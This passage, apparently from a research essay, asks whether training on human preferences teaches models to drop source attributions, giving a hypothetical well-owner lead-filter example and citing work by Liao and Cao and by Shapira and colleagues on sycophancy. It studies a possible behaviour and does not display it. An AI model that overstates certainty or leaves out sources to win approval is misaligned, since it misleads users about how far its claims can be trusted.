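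Training on human preferences could also discourage models from weighing evidence. Raters might compare two answers to the well owner, one stating that the filter removes 97% of lead and the other attributing that figure to the manufacturer and adding that the laboratory's report wasn't available. A hurried rater may prefer the first because it is shorter and more definite, and training would then reward the model for leaving out the source. This effect is also untested. Liao and Cao call deference to sources "a close cousin" of flattering users, but they didn't test whether the two have a common cause. Shapira and colleagues' test with a private grader counts against the idea that models seek approval at the moment they answer, but earlier training on people's preferences could still have left them with the habit.
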